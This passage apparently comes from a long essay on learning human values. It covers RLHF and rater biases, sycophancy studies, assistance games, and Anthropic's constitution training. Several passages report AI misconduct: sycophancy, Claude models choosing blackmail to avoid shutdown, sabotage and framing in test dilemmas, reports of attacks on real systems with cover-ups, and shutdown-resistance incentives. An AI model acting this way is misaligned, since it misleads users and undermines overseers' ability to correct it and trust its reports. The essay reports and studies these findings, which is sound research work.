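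| A person who is still learning (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*) | Average losses shrink to zero | Proofs | Reveals only the favourite option without further assumptions |
| Decisions under uncertainty (*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*) | Decisions reflect a trade-off between two kinds of mistake | Proofs | Covers only single yes-or-no decisions |
| Beliefs and anchors in economics (Rawat and Rust) | People choose well given their beliefs, and one reward in each state is known | Correct predictions in field experiments | A wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly |
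| Prediction of human choices (Binz and colleagues) | Nothing about which choices are mistakes | 10.7 million choices | Doesn't separate values from mistakes |

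## Does training on human feedback avoid the problem?

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to learn much of what people want from raters' judgements of the models' outputs. The standard version still assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, although it seems to need no theory of how people plan, because raters only say which of two answers is better.

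### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually has three steps:

1. The developer collects several answers to the same prompt from a language model, and raters choose the better answer in each pair.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. This is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, which should be higher for the answers that raters prefer.
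3. The developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step needs a formula that links rewards to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with beta set to 1.

Raters' comparisons between answers are a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. RLHF avoids this problem by assuming that raters are more likely to choose the better answer. This assumption is sensible when they can tell which answer is better.

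### A confident wrong answer

Suppose raters compare two answers to a medical question. One is confident and wrong, and the other is correct but hedged. The raters have no way to check, and 70 per cent of them prefer the confident one. The reward model then fits

r(wrong) − r(correct) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 30 per cent of raters who chose the correct answer are the ones who made a mistake.

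Adding raters with the same blind spot does not correct the error. With 100 raters, the estimate of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.4. With 10,000 raters, the margin shrinks to about 0.04, but the wrong answer still ranks higher.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, though it doesn't measure how often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the common errors in preference data and suggests fact-checking and expert raters as remedies. Both remedies add information that the original raters lacked.

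The third step of RLHF can make the error larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(w × reward)

Here w is the strength of the training. If the model originally gives the two medical answers equally often, then at a strength of 1 it gives the wrong one 70 per cent of the time, which is how often raters prefer it. At a strength of 3 it gives the wrong answer 93 per cent of the time, and at 5 almost 99 per cent. The change is smaller if the model rarely gave the wrong answer before training. If it did so 1 per cent of the time, a strength of 3 raises this to about 11 per cent.

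Shapira and colleagues also show that the preference of a majority of raters does not determine the direction of the effect. When there are many possible answers, the direction depends on the average of the log-odds, which were 0.85 in the calculation above. Suppose raters prefer the wrong answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the error is obvious. The average is −0.28, which favours the correct answers. A few comparisons in which raters clearly see the problem can therefore outweigh many in which they are slightly misled.

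### What comparisons improve

Judging a result is often easier than producing it. Someone who can't write a working program may still be able to see which of two programs does what they asked. Raters also don't have to carry out a long plan, so a weakness like giving in to temptation on the way to a café is less likely to distort the data. And the learner knows which options the rater had, so the errors that Freedman and colleagues studied don't arise.

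The developer can also choose the questions. If a demonstrator never goes near a certain square of a maze, the system may never learn how the demonstrator feels about it, but a developer can ask raters to compare two routes that differ only in that square.

These advantages depend on the raters having an opinion about the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that many RLHF tasks meet this condition, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They are more doubtful about judgements of political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people will answer a question they have no opinion about, and give an unrelated answer when asked again months later. People also construct preferences on the spot. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has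 a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent mortality rate.

In two existing sets of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions rather than purely random. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It also moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

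Consistency is only a partial test, however. A rater who always trusts a confident tone would pass it. Two raters can also each be consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Developers have not always tried to prevent this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who, in 2022, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

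### Modelling what evaluators believe

If a rater prefers a wrong answer because they think it is right, their preference is still informative about the answer they thought they were reading. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. A learner with access to the evaluators' beliefs could have treated their approval as approval of grasping the ball.

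Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this is possible. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw. Each feature has a weight, which says how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it. Then

true value = the sum, over features, of (amount really present × weight)

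evaluator's score = the sum, over features, of (amount the evaluator believes is present × weight)

The learner sees the scores and wants the true values. It can't determine the true values if some change to the weights would alter them without altering any of the scores. Lang and Forré's main result is that these changes account for all the remaining ambiguity:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

The function E turns weights into the evaluator's scores, and ker(E) is the set of changes to the weights that leave every score the same. V is the set of weights the learner considers possible, and Λ turns weights into true values. The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the evaluator believed they saw.

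In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews code and misses a security flaw. Suppose the evaluator values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −5. They give the flawed code a score of 2 because they think it works and has no flaw. If they never notice flaws, their scores will be the same whatever weight they put on flaws, and the learner might even infer that the evaluator likes them.

Now the developer adds working code with a flaw that the evaluator does notice, and the evaluator gives the code −3. The learner can work out that a flaw is worth −5. If it also knows that the first piece of code had a flaw that the evaluator missed, it can value that code at −3 despite the score of 2. This method requires the evaluator to catch some flaws, but not all of them.

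The same reasoning could correct the medical example. Suppose that when raters can check two equally confident answers, they choose the correct one 95 per cent of the time, which makes correctness worth about 2.9. If the developer knows that the raters couldn't tell which medical answer was right, the gap of 0.85 must come from the confident tone. The correct answer is then better by 2.9 minus 0.85, or about 2.1.

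This requires the learner to know which features matter, how far each is actually present, and what the evaluator believes about everything they score. The learner must also assume that the evaluator's only mistakes are false beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper on evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does, also requires the learner to know the evaluators' beliefs. One can always write down a belief model with a single feature called "goodness", as Lang and Forré note, but specifying how much goodness each behaviour contains would require already knowing the answer.

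Lang and Forré relax the requirement by letting the learner use a more flexible belief model, as long as that model can represent every combination of true values and scores that the correct model could produce. If the flexible model leaves no ambiguity about the values, the learner will still find the right ones. But flexibility can add ambiguity and never reduce it, so the learner may need more varied feedback.

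Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations. The AI model would first process an example normally, to identify the example's features, and then process it again with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator. The second set of representations would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and do not test it. The instruction might change the AI model's answers without changing its internal representations. Their main results also assume that evaluators give exact scores. If evaluators compare examples instead, the learner can recover scores only up to an added constant, and the guarantee then needs a further condition that AI models' representations usually don't meet.

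### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters who see exactly what an AI system did can also disagree about it because they expect it to do different things next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, while one who thinks it may swerve will prefer the long road, even if both raters are equally hurried.

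In a simpler example of theirs, a safe choice earns nothing, and a risky choice lets the system take a further action that either wins 10 or loses 10. Two people with the same reward function can have opposite preferences between these choices. Someone who expects the system to choose the winning action 80 per cent of the time will value the risky choice at 6 and prefer it, while someone who expects this only 40 per cent of the time will value it at −2 and prefer the safe choice.

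To test whether real people judge in this way, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook a slower car safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new videos, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and left less room for error, while the other drove more cautiously. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

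After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 participants in each. Those who had seen the bad driving preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that, ignoring ties, a random person who had seen the bad driving would have more cautious preferences than a random person who had seen the good driving about 65 per cent of the time. The group with no introductory video did not differ significantly from either other group.

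The result has some weaknesses. The researchers excluded more than 40 per cent of participants and used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The introductory videos may also have changed more than people's beliefs about the car, since watching a crash could make anyone more cautious for a while. But written comments did show that the group who saw the bad driving thought less of the car's abilities.

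Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge a system according to how capable it will be after training. They tested this with simulated raters and an agent that crossed a small grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. When half the agent's actions were random, its average return was −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed it never acted randomly. Raters with correct beliefs also produced the best results when the agent acted randomly 30 per cent of the time or not at all. But at 10 per cent, the average return was higher with raters who assumed it never acted randomly (3.11) than with raters who knew the true rate (1.47).

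One proposal is to tell raters about a system's limitations, or to keep showing them its latest behaviour during training. This may make a self-driving car safer, but it makes the raters' comparisons harder to interpret as evidence of what people value. Raters who know the car drives poorly may prefer that it go slowly, and a standard reward model would record this as a preference for slow driving. If the car later became an excellent driver, that preference would be out of date although nobody's values had changed.

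### Giving suspect judgements less weight

A developer who can't model raters' beliefs might still be able to tell which judgements to distrust. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own beta. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The method then sets

beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

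so beta is close to 1 when bias seems unlikely and falls towards 0 as D rises past a threshold θ. The number k controls how steep the fall is.

This method lowers beta only for choices that look biased, so it can correct a systematic bias, which lowering beta for everyone would not do. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If each biased choice gets a beta of 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9, the biased choices have a combined weight of 0.3 against 0.9, and the reward model scores the correct answer higher. To overturn the 70 per cent majority in the medical example, each vote for the wrong answer would need less than three-sevenths of the weight of each vote for the right one.

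The researchers tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases. A famous one describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. The researchers simulated raters who usually chose the biased answer, trained language models on their choices, and measured how often the models answered new questions correctly. Before this training, the model was right 42.4 per cent of the time.

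| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers with beta fixed at 1 (%) | Correct answers with adjusted beta (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

With three biased choices for every unbiased one, other fixed values of beta did about as badly as a beta of 1, which makes sense because a single beta only rescales the rewards.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds on which it was close to guessing.

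For each kind of bias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge systematically got the answer backwards, and reversed its verdicts if it did. They chose k and θ using questions with known answers. Using labels this way resembles Armstrong's proposal to combine a few labelled mistakes with everything people have written about themselves, and the result is some evidence that the proposal can work for biases psychologists have already described. It also shows how the sign problem can return in practice, because without the labels the method would have given more weight to some biased answers than to correct ones.

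All the questions had a best answer, which is not true of most questions about values. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic. It argues that the method intervenes only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

The method adjusts beta for each judgement, not each rater. *BA-DPO* (2026) does consider individual raters. It modifies direct preference optimisation, a version of RLHF that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. BA-DPO estimates how much a feature such as an answer's length sways raters on average, and how far each rater departs from that average. This requires knowing who made each judgement, which few public datasets record. One that does contains 30,847 judgements by 227 raters. The researchers still have to decide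 whether a preference for long answers is a bias, as some people may want more detail.

### Do raters' biases reach deployed models?

The best recent evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 publicly available models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

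In experiments with 2,405 participants, people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Collecting more feedback from satisfied users would probably not correct the problem.

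Cheng and colleagues did not trace the models' sycophancy to their training data, but other studies have examined parts of that link. An earlier analysis of human preference data, described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues looked for the same tendency in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

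A further experiment tested whether these scores affect behaviour. A language model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after RLHF training than before it.

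Evidence supports each step from raters' preferences to a model's behaviour, but it comes from different systems, and the reward models behind the leading commercial products are not public. Sycophancy may have other causes, such as the text that models learn from before RLHF.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making the model more sycophantic. If the user in the medical example already believed the confident wrong answer, the penalty would be 0.85, and the model would go back to giving that answer half the time. To apply the penalty, the developer would have to know that the user was wrong, which the raters had been unable to check.

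## Does alignment need a person's true values to be recovered?

How well an AI system needs to know a person's values depends on what it will do with them. Paul Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on the website Arbital, describes two extremes. At the ambitious extreme, the system learns what the person wants over the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want. At the narrow extreme, it learns the smaller goals the person is already pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment.

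A narrow system could help a student finish a paper without knowing why the student is writing it. An ambitious system might decide that the student would be happier in another career and work towards that instead. It could spend months on plans the student would never have chosen and could not easily evaluate, so it would have to be right about the student's values from the start.

### The case for ambitious value learning

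When Shah started his experiment on learning biases, he expected a superintelligent system to act as if it were maximising expected utility, always choosing whatever gives the highest average score on some utility function. He told Filan that the only remaining question would be which utility function it had, and that IRL seemed a natural way to find the right one. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, a Cambridge seminar announcement, Garriga Alonso (2019) described this approach as the traditional agenda of AI safety and almost the only solution if AI systems pursue long-term goals.

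Anyone who accepts this reasoning should make better models of human decision-making a priority, and research from Anca Dragan's group offers some hope that this would work. Simulations by Chan and colleagues and a proof by Hong and colleagues both suggest that a more accurate model, even an imperfect one, often leads to more accurate estimates of a person's values. If that holds widely, every advance in the psychology of decisions would help, even without a perfect theory.

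But the proof assumes that only a few numbers in the reward function are unknown. An ambitious learner would have to cover everything people care about, including situations nobody has faced. People often haven't worked out how they would judge such situations, so even with a perfect model of how they choose, there might be no preference to infer.

### Why Shah changed his mind

At the time of the experiment, Shah thought that ambitious value learning was the only option, and that it was hard but not doomed. By the time the paper appeared, more than a year later, he was no longer very hopeful. He doubted that anyone would need to infer all human values perfectly, without edge cases or uncertainties, and then optimise them as far as possible. He preferred systems that start with an adequate model of what people want and improve it while acting on it.

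Shah had also lost confidence in methods that need a particular structure, such as a trainable planner, and in methods that imitate calculations of expected value. He thought inferring norms was more promising. He still expected the impossibility result to cause trouble only in theory, so it was not his reason for losing confidence. When a reader asked whether adequate value learning was something that works in practice but not in theory, he said the main question was whether it would work in practice.

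In 2020, Shah told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from human behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would fail. He imagined AI systems that resemble very capable personal assistants. If someone asked one to design a city, it would read books on urban planning, look at what earlier planners had done, and perhaps survey the future residents. It would show the person its plans from time to time, explain its reasons, and change whatever the person disliked. The person would not demonstrate urban planning first. Filan suggested that watching people do the task might make up a fifth of this work, and Shah said he had imagined much less.

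Filan would rather have systems that carry out well-defined tasks, because it is easier to check whether a city is good than whether one's life has generally improved. Shah replied that people who hire personal assistants can presumably tell whether they help, and that a system able to deceive someone about their life could also deceive them about a city. He thought most of the safety would come from the system trying to help, even if at first it could only schedule meetings.

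Shah's assistant could therefore work on almost anything, but it would keep learning from the person instead of settling their values once and for all. Christiano reached a similar position starting from narrow value learning. He concluded in the same essay that researchers had dismissed this approach too quickly, and he expected it to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control. Help with short-term goals could be enough, because people with AI assistants might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans. They could also use the help to think about what they value, and an outcome might then count as valuable if they would judge it so after long deliberation.

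This puts off the question of people's true values until they are better equipped to answer it. But the assistants would influence the deliberation, and a long discussion with a sycophantic model like the one in Cheng and colleagues' experiments might only convince people that they were already right.

### How good must an assistant's human model be?

Shah accepted that even a helpful assistant would have to account for human biases at some point. He and Filan discussed someone who eats cake although it may shorten their life. Filan objected that the same person puts on a seatbelt, so a system watching them would infer that they want to live. Shah answered that a system which assumes optimal choices would reach the odder conclusion that people don't want to die in violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. Such a system can always make people's behaviour look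 optimal by adding distinctions like this.

If an assistant were unsure enough of its conclusion, it could ask the person about the cake. Researchers use assistance games to study decisions about whether to ask. In these games, a person and an AI system both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Shah considers this a good formal account of helpfulness, though it makes some false simplifying assumptions. The system does better if it learns from what the person does, asks when it is unsure, and saves each question until the answer matters.

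Suppose acting on a wrong guess would do the student 10 units of harm, and interrupting them with a question would do 0.5. If the system estimates a 20 per cent chance that its guess is wrong, the expected harm from acting is 2 units, so it asks. If its human model lowers that estimate to 1 per cent, the expected harm is only 0.1, so it acts without asking. A bad human model can therefore create misplaced confidence, as the Boltzmann assumption did in Chan and colleagues' simulations, and so prevent the question that would have exposed the mistake.

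An assistant can therefore be wrong about much of what a person wants, as long as it knows how uncertain to be. If it suggests a schedule of writing through the night, the student can refuse in a few seconds. But this works only for mistakes the person can see. A patient who cannot tell that a confident medical answer is wrong will approve of it, so the assistant also needs to know when a person's approval is good evidence. This requires less than a complete theory of human decisions, but it still requires some model of humans.

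People must also remain able to correct the system, and giving it a narrow task does not guarantee this. A system that maximises a fixed reward for booking appointments will book fewer if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to prevent that. In an assistance game, the system has an incentive to let a person switch it off, because that decision is evidence that it was doing something the person didn't want. This incentive disappears if the system becomes certain about what the person wants.

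### Is there a reward function to find?

Ambitious value learning and assistance games both assume that some reward function represents what the person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges this assumption and the wider view that alignment means satisfying preferences.

One of its objections is that people can't always compare their options. Suppose someone is torn between a job near their ageing parents and a job they would love, and an extra £100 a year for either job would not decide it. A reward function has to rate one job higher or both the same, but neither fits. If one job were better, the person would prefer it, and if the two were equal, the extra £100 should decide it. A Boltzmann learner that saw many such people split evenly would infer that the jobs were equally good, and might treat choosing for them at random as harmless.

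The alternatives the paper lists include models that give each option a range of values. If the job near home is worth between 4 and 8 and the other between 5 and 7, the ranges overlap and the person has no preference. If one job's range rises by 0.1, the person still has no preference, because the ranges still overlap.

Other preferences depend on what happened earlier. If two flatmates want to take turns cooking, who should cook tonight depends on who cooked yesterday. A reward that depends only on the present situation cannot express this. The preferences that people construct on the spot from reasons and values also vary with context and change over time. Utility theory does not help decide which preferences an AI system ought to serve, since a cruel person's preferences can be perfectly consistent.

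*Beyond Preferences* therefore proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone affected. A tutoring system, for example, would follow the standards that pupils, parents and teachers accept for a tutor, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the standards for a good assistant. Learning reward functions would still suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Choosing a route by time and tolls is probably such a task.

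*Beyond Preferences* covers many topics briefly and does not claim to prove any single thesis. A defender of reward functions could accept several of its points and extend the mathematics, for instance by including who cooked yesterday in the description of today's situation. Social roles also don't seem to avoid the inference problem. When parents say what a good tutor does, their judgements are behaviour too, and may be mistaken. A good assistant still has to work out what the person it is helping wants, and *Beyond Preferences* accepts that inferring this accurately will take richer models of people's limited rationality.

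### Values with reasons attached

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Beyond Preferences*, argues that preferences leave out too much. If someone puts their career before their relationships, the ranking is the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure from their family. Similarly, a preference for health doesn't show whether the person wants to be healthy so they can be there for their children. Someone who knew that reason could apply it to a new decision, such as whether to choose a treatment that would lengthen the person's life but keep them away from home.

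Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences by discarding those formed under addiction, or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that the theory of preferences can't define addiction or full information, so each repair depends on a value judgement from outside it. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that an observer needs a normative assumption. Even choosing what to ask someone requires one. To find out whether a person values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about particular conflicts, such as honesty against kindness, so they must already know what integrity involves.

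"Thick models of value" are a proposed family of methods that represent values together with the reasons for them and their connections to other values and to shared norms. Such a model should be able to tell a value from a passing fad or a compulsion, and growth from manipulation. In one example, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant establishes that the user means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

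Edelman and colleagues describe these methods as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. More examples may not resolve a further difficulty, which is that a model needs a rule to separate values from compulsions, and people will disagree about the rule. Some would call a person's heavy gaming a compulsion, and others would call it a vocation. Edelman and colleagues want to limit what can count as a value without favouring any particular values, but a rule that classifies the gaming as a compulsion already favours some values over others. Their approach would at least make the rule visible, so people could argue about it, whereas a Boltzmann model treats the hours of gaming as evidence of what the player wants without showing that a decision has been made.

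### Rationality as a learned norm

A more radical theory has no reward function. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) suggest that people act much as a language model writes, by continuing a pattern. In effect, a person asks what someone like them does in a situation like this, and answers from what they have absorbed of their culture. Tastes are a product of this process instead of an input to it. Rationality is also a norm, which a community maintains by approving of some ways of reasoning and disapproving of others.

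Leibo and colleagues apply this to a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They treat both answers as patterns, a short one and a longer one in which the person has learned to write down two equations. The usual view is that people who answer 10 cents have a reasoning faculty that failed to correct a hasty intuition. Longer reasoning doesn't always help. In an experiment Leibo and colleagues discuss, people read a table of results about gun control, and those who were good with numbers could be better at explaining away a result their political side disliked.

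If Leibo and colleagues are right, people have no hidden reward function for inverse reinforcement learning to recover, and no planner whose errors an observer could correct for. A learner could still find out what a community regards as a mistake, though there would be nothing more to find behind those judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann also observed that such judgements are detailed and vary between cultures, but they took this as a sign of how much information a learner lacks.

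The puzzle also shows a limit of the theory. A ball that cost 10 cents would bring the total to $1.20 in any culture. Leibo and colleagues can answer that some communities, such as scientists, have adopted norms that depend on feedback from the physical world and are reinforced by successful predictions, but values receive no such feedback. If a community approves of slavery, the theory can describe its norms and how they might change, but provides no standard by which the community is wrong. This is not a fault in a theory of how people behave, but an AI system that took the prevailing norms as its target would adopt the community's errors along with its values.

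Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the same facts as reward-based theories more simply. They don't claim that it predicts behaviour better. Simplicity is a weak reason for concluding that people have no underlying wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it is a poor way to choose between accounts of a person's values that predict the same behaviour. It is also debatable how simple the theory is, since it begins with a mind already trained on a whole culture.

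### Values in writing

Developers of leading models in 2026 combine RLHF with written principles while this debate continues. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which is about 20,000 words long, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. According to *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Anthropic uses the constitution both in supervised learning, where the model imitates examples, and in reinforcement learning, where the model receives scores for its answers.

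Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used tools. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table gives amounts of text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

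| Additional training | Misaligned choices (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values (about 30 million tokens) | 3 |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | 1 |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that included good reasons helped much more. Training on advice was the most efficient, although in those conversations the user had to make the decision and the model only discussed it. The model trained on advice also behaved best in a broader automated assessment, which is better evidence that it had learned something general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never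 resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Few of these were related to blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related test on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

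The theory of IRL would lead us to expect imitation learning results like these. Copied actions carried over poorly to new situations, as they did for the walking robot that lost two legs, and an explanation of the actions carried over better. But here the explanation came from a document instead of being inferred from anyone's behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also found that a model's answers about what Claude believes could differ from its answers about its own beliefs. Value learning usually assumes that a system will pursue the values it has learned, but a language model can learn what a document requires and still act otherwise.

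More recent evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reports are consistent with the earlier experiments, in which some training carried over and some did not, but they suggest that success on a set of fictional dilemmas was not typical. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the earlier experiments, had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most models at the time seemed to him pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones.

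### What the documents assume about people

Writing principles down removes some of the assumptions that IRL needs. We can learn that the writers value honesty without guessing how steeply they discount the future. The writers can also state normative assumptions, such as that a person's regret the next morning usually counts for more than their craving the night before. A constitution resembles Armstrong's labelled mistakes in this respect, but it consists of general statements about what matters, which a language model can interpret using what it learned in training.

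The statements are still human behaviour, and training on them assumes that the writers meant what they wrote and were right. Writers can forget a case, prefer what sounds good, or fail to foresee how two principles will conflict. They are also a small group, mostly at one company, whereas *Beyond Preferences* proposes that everyone affected negotiate the standards. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that might arise in millions of conversations a day. The company tries instead to develop "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually".

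Much therefore depends on interpretation. Edelman and colleagues criticise written principles because plain text doesn't settle what its terms mean or how they fit together. They give the example of an AI moderator that follows a rule against slurs but misses the reason for it, and so bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude interpreted the written principles. It produced training examples of good advice by drafting a reply to each user and then rewriting it to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the trained model made misaligned choices 19 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The researchers also used the reward model from RLHF to select good examples of behaviour in the dilemmas. This worked worse than having a language model judge the examples, and they believe the reward model was poor at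 recognising good behaviour in that setting. The written principles therefore corrected a weakness in the feedback, but the correction depended on how Claude interpreted them.

A constitution also describes what its writers want from the model, not what each user wants. A student who asks for help with a paper at midnight may be better served by a finished paper or by sleep. Even a principle of respecting the student's long-term interests would not show which the student would choose on reflection. The model has to judge that from a few messages, using ideas about human wants and weaknesses that it learned from human writing and that its developers never specified.
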